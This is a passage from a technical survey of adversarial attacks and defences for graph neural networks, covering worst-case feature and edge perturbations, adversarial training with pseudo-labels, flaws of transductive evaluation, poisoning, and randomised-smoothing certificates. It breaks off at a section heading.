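| Features | 88.1% / 87.7% | 51.6% / 53.7% | 0.9 / 1.0 |
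| Edges | 87.7% / 87.4% | 51.8% / 53.2% | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Weights | 87.6% / 87.6% | 53.1% / 51.9% | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Embeddings | 88.1% / 87.8% | 51.1% / 56.5% | 1.2 / 1.4 |

What was perturbed mattered more than whether the noise was random or adversarial. Perturbing embeddings gave better results, and with embeddings, random noise did better in 11 settings and adversarial noise in 10. The small adversarial lead in the last row comes entirely from the GCN on Squirrel. Without that setting, both averages are 1.2. Many of the differences are also smaller than the spread over the five runs.

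Clean accuracy is the wrong measure of defence, though, because two kinds of noise can improve it equally and still produce models that differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Yang and colleagues did test their models on graphs with edges altered by random insertions, Metattack and PGD, and they report benefits from perturbation, but they did not test any feature attacks.

Their adversary may also have been weak. To save time, they replaced the gradient search with a generator, a small network that learns to produce harmful noise. The generator can change edges only by deleting existing ones. If it found poor perturbations, adversarial training would look much like training with random perturbations. The comparison doesn't show how close the generator came to the worst case.

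### The worst feature change in a linearised GCN

Mafi and colleagues proved a formula that gives the exact worst case for a GCN without its nonlinear steps, so no search is needed. A feature change $\Delta X$ changes this model's output by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is again the product of all the layers' weights. The attacker may change every feature of every node, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to at most $b^2$, or equivalently $\|\Delta X\|_F\le b$.

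A shorter argument than theirs gives the same answer. The effect can't exceed the product of the most that each factor can contribute:

$$\|\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_F\ \le\ \|\hat{A}\|^L\,\|\Delta X\|_F\,\|W\|\ \le\ b\,\sigma_1.$$

Here $\|\hat{A}\|$ and $\|W\|$ are spectral norms. The first equals 1 for every graph, and the second is written $\sigma_1$. To reach the bound, $\Delta X$ must line up with the direction each matrix shrinks least or stretches most.

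For the graph, that direction is the vector $v$ with entries $v_i=\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one. Neighbour averaging leaves it unchanged:

$$(\hat{A}v)_i=\sum_j\frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}}\sqrt{\tilde{d}_j}=\frac{\tilde{d}_i}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i}}=v_i.$$

In a connected graph, any pattern perpendicular to $v$ shrinks with every layer. For the weights, the direction is the unit vector $w_1$ of features that $W$ stretches by the full factor $\sigma_1$. The worst change combines the two:

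$$\Delta X^\star = b\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\,w_1^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so all nodes' features move along the same direction $w_1$, and the size of the move at node $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i}$. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle because the sizes depend only on the graph and the direction depends only on the weights.

The four-paper graph is a star, with paper 2 at the centre and three leaves around it. The values of $\tilde{d}$ are 4 for the centre and 2 for each leaf, 10 in total. The centre therefore gets 40% of the squared budget and each leaf 20%. With $b=1$, the centre moves by $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.632$ and each leaf by $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.447$. After averaging, paper 1 has moved by

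$$0.5\times 0.447+0.354\times 0.632 = 0.447,$$

exactly as far as before, so the averaging has not weakened the attack at all.

Dividing the budget equally among the four papers still achieves 98% of the maximum squared effect. Keeping the 40/20 split but moving the centre in the opposite direction from the leaves achieves only 10%, because the changes offset each other in the averaging. The attacker therefore gains far more from moving linked nodes in the same direction than from getting the exact proportions right.

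Mafi and colleagues show that when an attacker has a single target, the best rank-one change instead alters each node's features in proportion to the node's influence on that target. If the target is paper 1 in a one-layer model, two thirds of the squared budget go to paper 1 and one third to paper 2.

The theorem has several limits. It maximises the movement of the scores, which need not cause the most errors, and it assumes an attacker with access to every node. It also ignores ReLU. On real two-layer GCNs with the nonlinearity restored, a 40-step PGD search did more damage at the same budget on all four citation networks:

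| Accuracy points lost at budget $b=10$ | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form attack | 17.2 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 23.0 | 24.1 | 76.2 | 64.1 |

The formula is thus a fast approximation to the worst case for a real GCN, and sometimes a rather weak one.

### How much of the worst case random noise reaches

The same linear model shows how little random noise can do. Suppose a defender adds independent noise with mean zero to all $D$ features of all $N$ nodes, and gives each entry variance $b^2/(ND)$. The expected squared size of the noise is then $b^2$, the same as the attacker's budget. Its expected squared effect is

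$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_F^2=\frac{b^2}{ND}\,\|\hat{A}^L\|_F^2\,\|W\|_F^2.$$

$\|\hat{A}^L\|_F^2$ is the sum of $N$ squared eigenvalues, none greater than 1, so it is at most $N$. With $C$ classes, $W$ has at most $C$ directions that it doesn't reduce to zero, and it stretches none of them by more than $\sigma_1$, so $\|W\|_F^2\le C\sigma_1^2$. Putting these together,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_F^2\ \le\ \frac{C}{D}\,b^2\sigma_1^2.$$

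The worst case is $b^2\sigma_1^2$, so random noise achieves at most a fraction $C/D$ of it on average. On Cora, with 7 classes and 1,433 features, that fraction is $7/1433$, or under 0.5%. Random noise would have to be at least 14 times as large to match the attacker's squared effect.

This is because nearly all of the noise falls on combinations of words that don't affect the model's output. The bound $C/D$ is 0.6% on Pubmed and 0.16% on Citeseer. On OGB-arXiv, which has 40 classes and only 128 features, it is 31%, so the argument against random noise is much weaker there. The true fraction is lower than the bound on any graph where averaging cancels part of the noise. In the four-paper graph with one layer and $W=I$, for example, $C/D$ is 1 but the true fraction is 0.39.

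An experiment by Mafi and colleagues agrees with this. At budget 10, they replaced the node sizes, the feature direction or both with random ones. Their fully random change has the same expected squared effect as in the calculation above. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended GCN.

| Dataset | No attack | Both random | Only feature direction random | Only node sizes random | Neither random |
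|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| Citeseer | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 74.3% | 28.1% |
| Pubmed | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 42.4% |

Random changes at this budget have almost no effect on accuracy, while an attack of equal size lowers it by 12 to 57 points. Training on random noise of this size would rarely include the inputs that make the model fail. Random noise can still help in other ways, such as by widening margins, and a defender can use much more of it than an attacker's budget allows.

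The results for Cora and Citeseer need careful interpretation because those datasets have binary features. A budget of 10 allows a change as large as flipping 100 words across the graph, since both have a squared size of 100. Spread over Cora's 2,708 papers, that budget changes the average paper's features by only about 0.2. Adding or deleting one word changes them by 1, so no real edit could produce most of these perturbations.

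### SepAT trains against the closed-form attack

The formula removes the expensive part of adversarial training, since the program can compute $\Delta X^\star$ without a gradient search. Mafi and colleagues' training method, SepAT, does this in each step:

1. Update the estimate of $w_1$ from the current weights. One round of a cheap iterative method is enough if it starts from the previous estimate. The node sizes depend only on the graph, so the program computes them once.
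2. Form $\Delta X^\star$ and run the model on $X$, $X+\Delta X^\star$ and $X-\Delta X^\star$.
3. Add to the ordinary loss a penalty on the squared distance between the clean output and each of the two altered outputs, averaged over the labelled nodes.
4. Update the weights.

Training uses both signs because ReLU can respond quite differently to an increase and a decrease. The budget rises from 0 to 10 over the first 50 epochs, as training became erratic without this gradual increase. Penalising $\sigma_1$ directly would be simpler but doesn't work, because shrinking all the weights reduces the attack's effect and the clean margins by the same factor.

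The next table gives accuracy without an attack and under the closed-form attack at budget 10, using whichever sign does more harm. Mafi and colleagues call the accuracy under attack "worst-case accuracy".

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
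| Pubmed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

On Cora, SepAT raises accuracy under attack by 25.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. On Pubmed, it raises accuracy under attack by only 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.2. Since Pubmed has only three classes, a model that assigned every node to the same class could score about 40%, so SepAT may have provided almost no protection on this dataset.

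According to Mafi and colleagues, the Pubmed result is weak because the penalty covers the feature direction $w_1$ but not the amplification by the graph, which causes most of the damage on continuous features. This explanation seems to conflict with their loss, where the $\Delta X^\star$ in the penalty includes the node sizes as well as $w_1$, so the cause remains unclear.

The size of the gain on Cora also depends heavily on the setup. At the same budget and under the same kind of attack, the undefended GCN scores 16.0% in this test but 65.4% in the experiment with random directions, which is higher than SepAT's 41.3% in this test. The two experiments split the nodes differently, with 140 training labels in this test and about 270 in the other, and they may also scale the features differently.

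SepAT's main weakness is that it protects against attacks in only one direction. On Cora, $W$ has up to seven directions that affect the output. In the linear model, an attack along the second strongest has $\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$ times the squared effect of an attack along the strongest, which is almost as much if $\sigma_2$ is close to $\sigma_1$. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks in other directions. PGD did more damage than the closed-form attack to undefended GCNs, so the accuracies in the table probably overestimate worst-case accuracy. A defender who uses SepAT should attack the finished model with PGD, using the model's own gradients, several random starts and no restriction on direction.

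## Training with worst-case edge changes

The gradient search is harder to apply to edges, which cannot change by small amounts. An attacker can flip any pair of nodes, deleting the edge if it exists and inserting it if it doesn't. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Cora has 2,708 papers, which gives about 3.7 million pairs and about 6.7 trillion ways to flip two of them. OGB-arXiv has 14.3 billion pairs, so even storing a gradient for each is a problem.

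A gradient is also an unreliable guide to the effect of a whole edge. Suppose the edge between papers 1 and 4 in the four-paper graph could have any strength $s$ between 0 and 1. Paper 1's margin would then be

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2+s}}-\frac{s}{2+s}.$$

At $s=0$ the margin is 0.354 and its slope is −0.588, so linear extrapolation gives a margin of −0.235 for a full edge. The true value is −0.045. An edge of half strength leaves the margin at 0.116, and the predicted class changes only once $s$ exceeds 0.84. Mujkanovic and colleagues list this relaxation gap and limited scalability as the main drawbacks of gradient attacks that treat edges as continuous.

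### Projected gradient descent on edges

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave each pair of nodes a probability of flipping. With these probabilities in a matrix $P$, the altered graph is

$$A' = A + (1-2A)\circ P,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $1-2A$ is $+1$ where an edge is missing and $-1$ where one exists, so the same formula covers insertions and deletions. The attack then works as follows:

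1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of $P$, and move $P$ in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. If the total still exceeds the budget $\Delta$, go back to the unclipped values, subtract the same number $\mu$ from all of them and clip again, choosing $\mu$ so that the total equals $\Delta$.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 200 times.
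4. Draw 20 random graphs, flipping each pair with its probability, and keep the most harmful graph that respects the budget.

The projection in step 2 has no simple formula for $\mu$, but the total falls steadily as $\mu$ grows, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. The projection controls only the expected number of flips, and a random draw can exceed the budget, so step 4 has to check each draw.

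With a budget of 5% of the edges, this attack cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.8% to 72.0%. The simpler DICE attack, which doesn't use gradients, only reduced it to 81.1%.

Xu and colleagues then used the attack for what they call the first optimisation-based adversarial training of GNNs. Their program alternates 20 attack steps with one weight update, for 1,000 rounds instead of the usual 200. They also doubled the hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the model more capacity for the harder task. The procedure in their paper has no rounding step, so the model trains on graphs with fractional edges.

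Accuracy under attack rose from 72.0% to 78.0% on Cora and from 64.0% to 67.8% on Citeseer, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Larger training budgets reduced clean accuracy, to 78.7% on Cora at a budget of 20%, and Xu and colleagues recommended a budget of 10%. These tests were transductive, and later work gave a different explanation for most of the improvement.

### PR-BCD searches a random block of pairs

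*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) made the search feasible on large graphs with PR-BCD, short for Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent. It considers only a random block of $b$ pairs at a time:

1. Sample $b$ pairs and fix the flip probability of every other pair at zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the probabilities in the block.
3. Project them onto the global budget, as in PGD.
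4. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities and replace the rest with newly sampled pairs. The program replaces every pair whose probability is zero, and at least the lower half of the block.
5. After the last step, draw several graphs and keep the most harmful one within the budget.

The edge changes kept in each round accumulate over many rounds, a process that *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) compares to survival of the fittest. Memory use grows with the size of the block rather than the total number of node pairs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) reports that the attack has run on graphs of up to 100 million nodes.

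The drawback is that the search never examines most pairs of a large graph. On OGB-arXiv, Gosch and colleagues use blocks of 3 million pairs and 400 steps. Even if every step replaced the whole block, the search would cover only about 8% of the pairs. The 2021 paper argues that an effective attack need not test every edge. In its experiments, block size made little difference on small graphs but mattered more on large ones. On the small graphs, PR-BCD matched and sometimes beat the full search. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients outright and needs even less memory.

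### LR-BCD adds a budget for each node

PR-BCD's projection can use most of the budget on a few nodes and so replace all their neighbours. LR-BCD, the attack by Gosch and colleagues, changes only the projection, so that it respects local budgets as well as the global one. The closest point that satisfies thousands of local limits at once is hard to compute, so LR-BCD fills the budgets greedily. It goes through the node pairs from the highest value to the lowest and keeps a pair only if the global budget and both nodes' budgets have enough left.

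For example, take four nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in a larger graph. Node $a$ has four neighbours and the others have two each. With local budgets of half the number of neighbours, $a$ can take part in two changes and the others in one. The global budget is 2. Suppose a gradient step has given five pairs the values in the second column:

| Pair | Value after gradient step | Global projection | Greedy projection | Reason for the greedy result |
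|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Fits all budgets |
| $b$–$c$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | $b$ has only 0.1 left |
| $a$–$d$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fits all budgets |
| $b$–$d$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | $b$ has only 0.1 left |
| $a$–$c$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Fits all budgets |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | |

The global projection subtracts $\mu=0.2$ from every value. The total then meets the global budget, but node $b$ takes part in $0.7+0.6+0.2=1.5$ expected changes, which exceeds its local budget of 1. The greedy projection stays within every limit.

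At the end, LR-BCD goes through the list once more and counts each pair as a whole change. It accepts $a$–$b$, rejects $b$–$c$ because $b$ has nothing left, accepts $a$–$d$ and stops, because the global budget is used up. Unlike PR-BCD, it needs no random draws. (The main text of the 2023 paper gives a pair that doesn't fit whatever budget remains, but the pseudocode skips it, as here.)

Sorting the block is the slowest part of the projection, so LR-BCD takes about as much time and memory as PR-BCD. When Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits, LR-BCD did about as much damage as PR-BCD on Cora-ML, which suggests that the greedy shortcut weakens the attack only slightly. With the limits, LR-BCD did less damage, as expected when fewer changes are allowed.

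### The full training loop

Gosch and colleagues combine these attacks with pseudo-labels, which are the classes that an ordinarily trained model predicts for unlabelled nodes. Training on pseudo-labels is known as self-training. The final model $f_\theta$ solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{(A',X)\in\mathcal{B}}\Big\{\sum_{i\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,\hat{y}_i\big)\Big\},$$

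where $V_L$ contains the labelled nodes and $\hat{y}_i$ is the pseudo-label of node $i$. The procedure is:

1. Train a first model on the labelled nodes of the clean training graph. Store its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as pseudo-labels.
2. Start a new model with random weights and train it on the clean graph for ten epochs, using both labels and pseudo-labels. This warm-up makes training more stable.
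3. In every later epoch, attack the current model with 20 steps of PR-BCD or LR-BCD, starting from the clean training graph. The training budget is usually 20%.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph.
5. Attack the validation graph in the same way, and save the weights if the validation loss is the lowest so far.
6. Stop when 200 epochs bring no improvement, or after 3,000 epochs.

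The printed pseudocode adds the gradient in step 4, which would raise the loss, so a program should subtract it.

Step 5 matters because clean validation accuracy would favour weights that do well without an attack. Both the attack and the training use a loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which flattens for nodes far from the decision boundary. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that an attack using a plain average of the margins can waste edge changes on nodes whose predictions it has already flipped.

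The final test uses a stronger attack than training does, with 400 steps instead of 20. This attack is also adaptive, since it uses the gradients of the finished model. On OGB-arXiv, training with LR-BCD took about ten seconds per epoch and less than 20 GB of memory. Xu and colleagues' method would have needed several terabytes because it handles all pairs of nodes at once.

### Learnable propagation weights

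Adversarial training can only make a model robust if the model is able to represent a robust solution. The weights that a GCN gives to neighbours depend on the graph alone, so training cannot reduce the influence of an inserted neighbour except through the feature weights. Gosch and colleagues therefore used GPRGNN, an existing model that learns how much to rely on near and distant nodes. It first runs each node's features through an ordinary neural network, which gives a matrix $H$, and then computes

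$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H\Big).$$

The coefficient $\gamma_0$ weights a node's own features, $\gamma_1$ weights one round of neighbour averaging, $\gamma_2$ weights two rounds, and so on. Training fits all eleven coefficients. A model with only $\gamma_0$ ignores the edges, and one with only $\gamma_1$ corresponds to a single GCN layer.

The four-paper graph shows how this can help. With $H=X$, inserting edge 1–4 changes paper 1's margin as follows:

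| Propagation weights | Original graph | Edge 1–4 added |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.354 | −0.045 |
| Two rounds only | 0.265 | 0.061 |
| Half on each | 0.309 | 0.008 |

A model that learned to weight both numbers of rounds equally would still narrowly classify paper 1 as N. No other single edge change would flip it to T. The second round helps because paper 2's average already includes paper 3, which also contains "neuron", so more genuine evidence reaches paper 1.

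*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) provides evidence from a different kind of model that flexibility matters. It compares a GCN with Graphormer, which learns which other nodes to attend to, on a fake-news dataset where the attacker injects nodes. With ordinary training, Graphormer was among the least robust models in the study. Adversarial training made it far more robust than the GCN, which gained little.

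Flexibility also lets the model learn an undesirable solution. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with PR-BCD, which has no local budgets, the model learned large values for $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, a smaller one for $\gamma_4$, and values near zero for odd numbers of rounds. They interpret the even rounds as carrying mainly a node's own information, which travels to its neighbours and back. An earlier study had found similar coefficients on graphs whose edges carry no information about the classes.

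The model's response makes sense because the attacks it trained on could replace all of a node's neighbours. The neighbours then provide no reliable information about the node's class, so the model minimises its worst-case loss by relying on the node's own features. Local budgets leave at least half of each node's original neighbours in place, so the model can still learn from them. GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD kept using the neighbourhood on all four citation networks for which Gosch and colleagues plot the coefficients.

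### Where the earlier gains came from

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, including those on GraphAT and LAT-GCN. All eight tested their models in the transductive setting, where a model can be perfectly robust just by storing a copy of the clean graph. No practical GNN does this, but training on pseudo-labels can have a similar effect. Pseudo-labels are predicted from the clean graph for the unlabelled nodes, which in this setting include the test nodes. The model is therefore trained on what an accurate model would predict for each test node without an attack.

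Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with pseudo-labels, and with both to measure how much the pseudo-labels contributed. They followed Xu and colleagues' method, which they report also used pseudo-labels. Most of the robustness came from the pseudo-labels. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it without pseudo-labels could make the model less robust. The results were similar for other architectures, on Citeseer, and with a smaller training budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already left adversarial training out of their study of defences, partly because its gains seemed to come from self-training.

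In a second experiment, Gosch and colleagues exploited the theoretical loophole in practice by training GPRGNN transductively with pseudo-labels and a training budget of 100% of the edges. On Cora, the model's accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD changed as many edges as the graph contains. The most damaging of the four attacks tested lowered it only to 80.6%.

No useful GNN should withstand that much rewiring. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the edges and had memorised the pseudo-label that went with each node's features. This works only for nodes that were present during training.

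Pseudo-labels do not inherently give a model advance information about the test nodes. In the inductive setting, they cover only unlabelled training nodes, but they can still make the model more robust by giving it many more examples.

### The inductive results of 2023

Gosch and colleagues repeated the comparison with validation and test nodes removed from the training graph. They used 20 labelled training nodes per class, set aside 10% of all nodes for testing, and averaged results over three random splits. On Citeseer, changing 25% of edges with LR-BCD reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 45.3%. The accuracy of GPRGNN with the full training method fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%.

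The two models differ in architecture, pseudo-labels and adversarial training, so the 24.8-point gap reflects all three. The table separates their effects, with each step adding to the one before it. Accuracy is in percent under LR-BCD at 25%.

| Dataset | GCN: ordinary → pseudo-labels → adversarial | GPRGNN: ordinary → pseudo-labels → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 → 54.5 → 56.2 | 50.8 → 63.7 → 70.1 |
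| Cora | 47.9 → 57.3 → 58.3 | 61.7 → 67.6 → 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 → 55.8 → 59.4 | 57.0 → 65.5 → 74.4 |
| Pubmed | 52.8 → 57.9 → 60.7 | 54.0 → 61.8 → 74.7 |

On Citeseer, switching to GPRGNN accounts for 5.5 of the 24.8 points, pseudo-labels for 12.9 and adversarial training for 6.4. So even in the fair setting, pseudo-labels contributed more than adversarial training on Citeseer and Cora, though less on Cora-ML and Pubmed.

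Adversarial training improved GPRGNN by 2.4 to 12.9 points over pseudo-labels alone, but improved the GCN by only 1.0 to 3.6. This gap is the best evidence in these experiments that learnable propagation weights help. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because the Citeseer test set has only about 210 papers and its standard errors reach four points.

Pseudo-labels also complicate the comparison with other defences. Soft Median GDC, which replaces neighbour averaging with a robust median, kept 61.5% accuracy on Citeseer in the same test. Gosch and colleagues trained it without pseudo-labels, however, and GPRGNN with pseudo-labels but no adversarial training scored slightly higher. In a separate run, GRAND, which hides random nodes' features in training, stayed below 60%, while adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 64.6%.

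The method also helped on the heterophilic Squirrel graph. GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD at 25% rose from 28.4% to 33.8%, while its clean accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.8%.

Results on OGB-arXiv were much weaker. All its training nodes have labels, so pseudo-labels don't apply. Adversarial training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the same attack by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and clean accuracy fell by one point. Training with PR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's accuracy under PR-BCD, for instance from 50.3% to 44.4% at a budget of 10%.

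The advantage of learnable weights also disappeared on the large graph. APPNP, which averages over many rounds with fixed weights, gained up to 5.6 points from LR-BCD training. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the large graph's different structure is responsible, since changing 1–2% of its edges is already very damaging. Another reason may be that the search covers only a small part of the possible edges. The strong results on small citation networks therefore do not reliably predict results on a large payment network.

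### What later work has confirmed or revised

Later researchers have accepted the criticism of transductive tests, although not all could act on it. *AuditVotes* (2025) keeps validation and test nodes out of the training graph for this reason. *EvA* (2025) also tests inductively, because transductive tests make adversarially trained and self-trained models look more robust than they are. Its attack uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients, so the relaxation gap doesn't affect it.

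*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) calls the transductive setup flawed but still uses it. The paper's method measures uncertainty on a set of calibration nodes, and in the inductive setting an attack on new nodes would also change the predictions for those calibration nodes.

The claim that adversarial training is the best available defence has held up less well. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD was the most robust of the existing methods tested, keeping 48.5% accuracy under a PR-BCD attack with a budget of 50%. But an ordinarily trained GPRGNN kept 15.7 points more when a separate model repaired the graph first.

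In the same paper, adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 1.6 points compared with self-training alone, which revises the view that robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The 2023 results are compatible with this. Adversarially trained GPRGNN beat an ordinary GCN by 1.7 points on clean Citeseer, but an ordinary GPRGNN scored slightly higher than both.

Some newer methods replace the gradient attack with a network that proposes edge changes. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that gives each pair of nodes a flip probability and mixes these probabilities into the graph with the same formula as PGD. A second network penalises altered graphs that look unrealistic. Realistic changes are not necessarily the most harmful, so a defender would need to check that the generator raises the classifier's loss about as much as PR-BCD does at the same budget.

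### When the training graph is already poisoned

Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training may reinforce an attack if the attacker has already edited the training graph. Training then searches for harmful graphs near the poisoned one and labels them all with the original classes.

The four-paper graph shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the attacker inserted edge 1–4 before training, paper 1 has the label N, and the defender allows one change per training step. The search starts from the poisoned graph, in which paper 1's margin is −0.045:

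| Change to the poisoned graph | Margin of paper 1 |
|---|---|
| Delete edge 1–4, which restores the clean graph | 0.354 |
| Insert edge 1–3 | 0.250 |
| Delete edge 2–3 | 0.000 |
| Insert edge 3–4 | 0.000 |
| Delete edge 2–4 | −0.075 |
| Delete edge 1–2 | −0.408 |

The clean graph is one change away, but training never uses it because the search selects the change that gives the highest loss, which is deleting paper 1's only genuine citation. The model then has to learn that a paper whose only neighbour is about theory belongs to neural networks, which is the wrong rule for clean graphs. A larger budget brings more clean graphs within reach, but it also allows worse ones, which the search selects.

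Pseudo-labels can add to the problem. The first model trains on the poisoned graph, so its mistakes become labels for the second.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. A proper test would need a poisoning attack that accounts for the whole training process, including the hundreds of attacks that run inside it. Mujkanovic and colleagues considered that too much computation and left it out of their study. A defender who has a copy of the graph from before outsiders could edit it can avoid the problem by training on that copy.

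Without such a copy, a method designed for poisoning is a better choice. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' votes, so a few poisoned edges or labels can corrupt only some of the votes. Because each part contains very few labels, the method adds pseudo-labels and predicted edges to each part.

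That paper also applies a test useful for every defence against edge changes: a defended GNN is only worth using if its accuracy under attack is higher than the clean accuracy of a neural network that ignores edges, because edge changes cannot affect that network. Adversarially trained GPRGNN probably passes on Cora, where its accuracy under LR-BCD was 70.0%. Kipf and Welling's model without neighbour mixing scored 55.1% with the same number of labels per class, although on a different split.

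## Obtaining guarantees from random edge changes

Accuracy under attack, the measure used so far, depends on the attack algorithm, and a better algorithm might do more damage. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the most common answer. The larger the majority, the more changes an attacker needs to overturn it. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents a version that suits sparse graphs and works with any GNN.

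### Voting over random copies

Take any trained GNN $f$ as the base model. Let $\phi(A)$ be a noisy copy of the graph, in which each edge disappears with probability $p_-$ and each missing edge appears with probability $p_+$. The smoothed model gives node $v$ the class

$$g(A)_v=\arg\max_y\ \Pr\big(f(\phi(A))_v=y\big).$$

The probability of the winning class is its vote share. To classify a node and check for a guarantee:

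1. Draw many noisy copies, for example 100,000.
2. Run the base model on each copy and count how often it predicts each class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the true vote share of the winning class.
4. Work out the smallest vote share this class could have after any attack within the budget.
5. If that is still above one half, no such attack can change the prediction.

Because the vote share comes from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The defender sets this chance in advance, for example at 5%.

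DropEdge removes random edges only during training, so it has no vote share to bound. By contrast, smoothing's guarantee holds however the base model was trained. Bojchevski and colleagues still train the base model on noisy copies, because the correct class wins the vote only if the model classifies enough such copies correctly.

### The bound for inserted edges

Suppose $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, and an attacker inserts one edge. The clean and attacked graphs then differ in a single pair of nodes. The noise treats every pair independently, so only this pair can make the two sets of noisy copies differ:

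| The pair in the noisy copy | Probability, clean graph | Probability, attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| Edge | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The bound doesn't use any information about which copies produce the votes for the winning class, so it assumes the worst case. In that case the votes come from the copies that the attack makes rarer, which are those with the highest ratio. If the clean vote share is $p\le 0.99$, all the votes can come from copies without the edge. After the attack their share is $0.6/0.99$ times as large, and it stays above one half if

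$$p>\frac{0.5\times 0.99}{0.6}=0.825.$$

For two inserted edges, sort the noisy copies by how many of the two edges they contain:

| Inserted edges present in the copy | Probability, clean graph | Probability, attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9801 | 0.36 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.48 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.0006 |

In the worst case, the winning class's votes again come from the copies with the highest ratio first. The first row accounts for 0.9801 of the clean vote share but only 0.36 after the attack. The other 0.14 needed to reach one half must come from the second row, where it corresponds to $0.14\times 0.0198/0.48\approx 0.0058$ of the clean vote share. The threshold is therefore about 98.6%.

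With $r$ inserted edges the table has $r+1$ rows, whatever the size of the graph. The ratio for copies that contain $k$ of the inserted edges is

$$\left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r-k}.$$

The calculation for deletions is the same, with the two probability columns exchanged. A guarantee against one deleted edge requires a clean vote share of only 69.7%, because that edge is already missing from 60% of the noisy copies of the clean graph.

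Requiring more than half the votes is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. Bojchevski and colleagues also give a version that compares the winning class with the runner-up, and it usually certifies more nodes.

### Using deletions alone

A defender can also set $p_+=0$, which amounts to using DropEdge's noise at test time too. This gives some protection even against insertions. If $p_-=0.6$ and the attacker inserts one edge, the noise removes that edge from 60% of the copies. Those copies are distributed exactly like noisy copies of the clean graph, so a class with a clean vote share of $p$ keeps a share of at least $0.6p$. It therefore keeps its majority if $p$ is above 83.3%.

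With two inserted edges, only 36% of the copies are free of both, so no vote share can guarantee a majority. A guarantee against $r$ insertions requires $p_-^{\,r}>0.5$. A drop rate of 0.5 therefore can't guarantee anything against insertions. A rate of 0.8 can provide a guarantee against three insertions, but it leaves each node with a fifth of its neighbours on average.

Bojchevski and colleagues found that against attackers who only delete edges, they could certify clearly more nodes when their random noise also only deleted edges. They say this guarantee is also useful when someone has already inserted edges into the observed graph. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, so a guarantee against that many deletions means that the smoothed model would give the same answer on the clean graph. The guarantee doesn't repair a base model that learned from the inserted edges.

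### How much noise a graph can take

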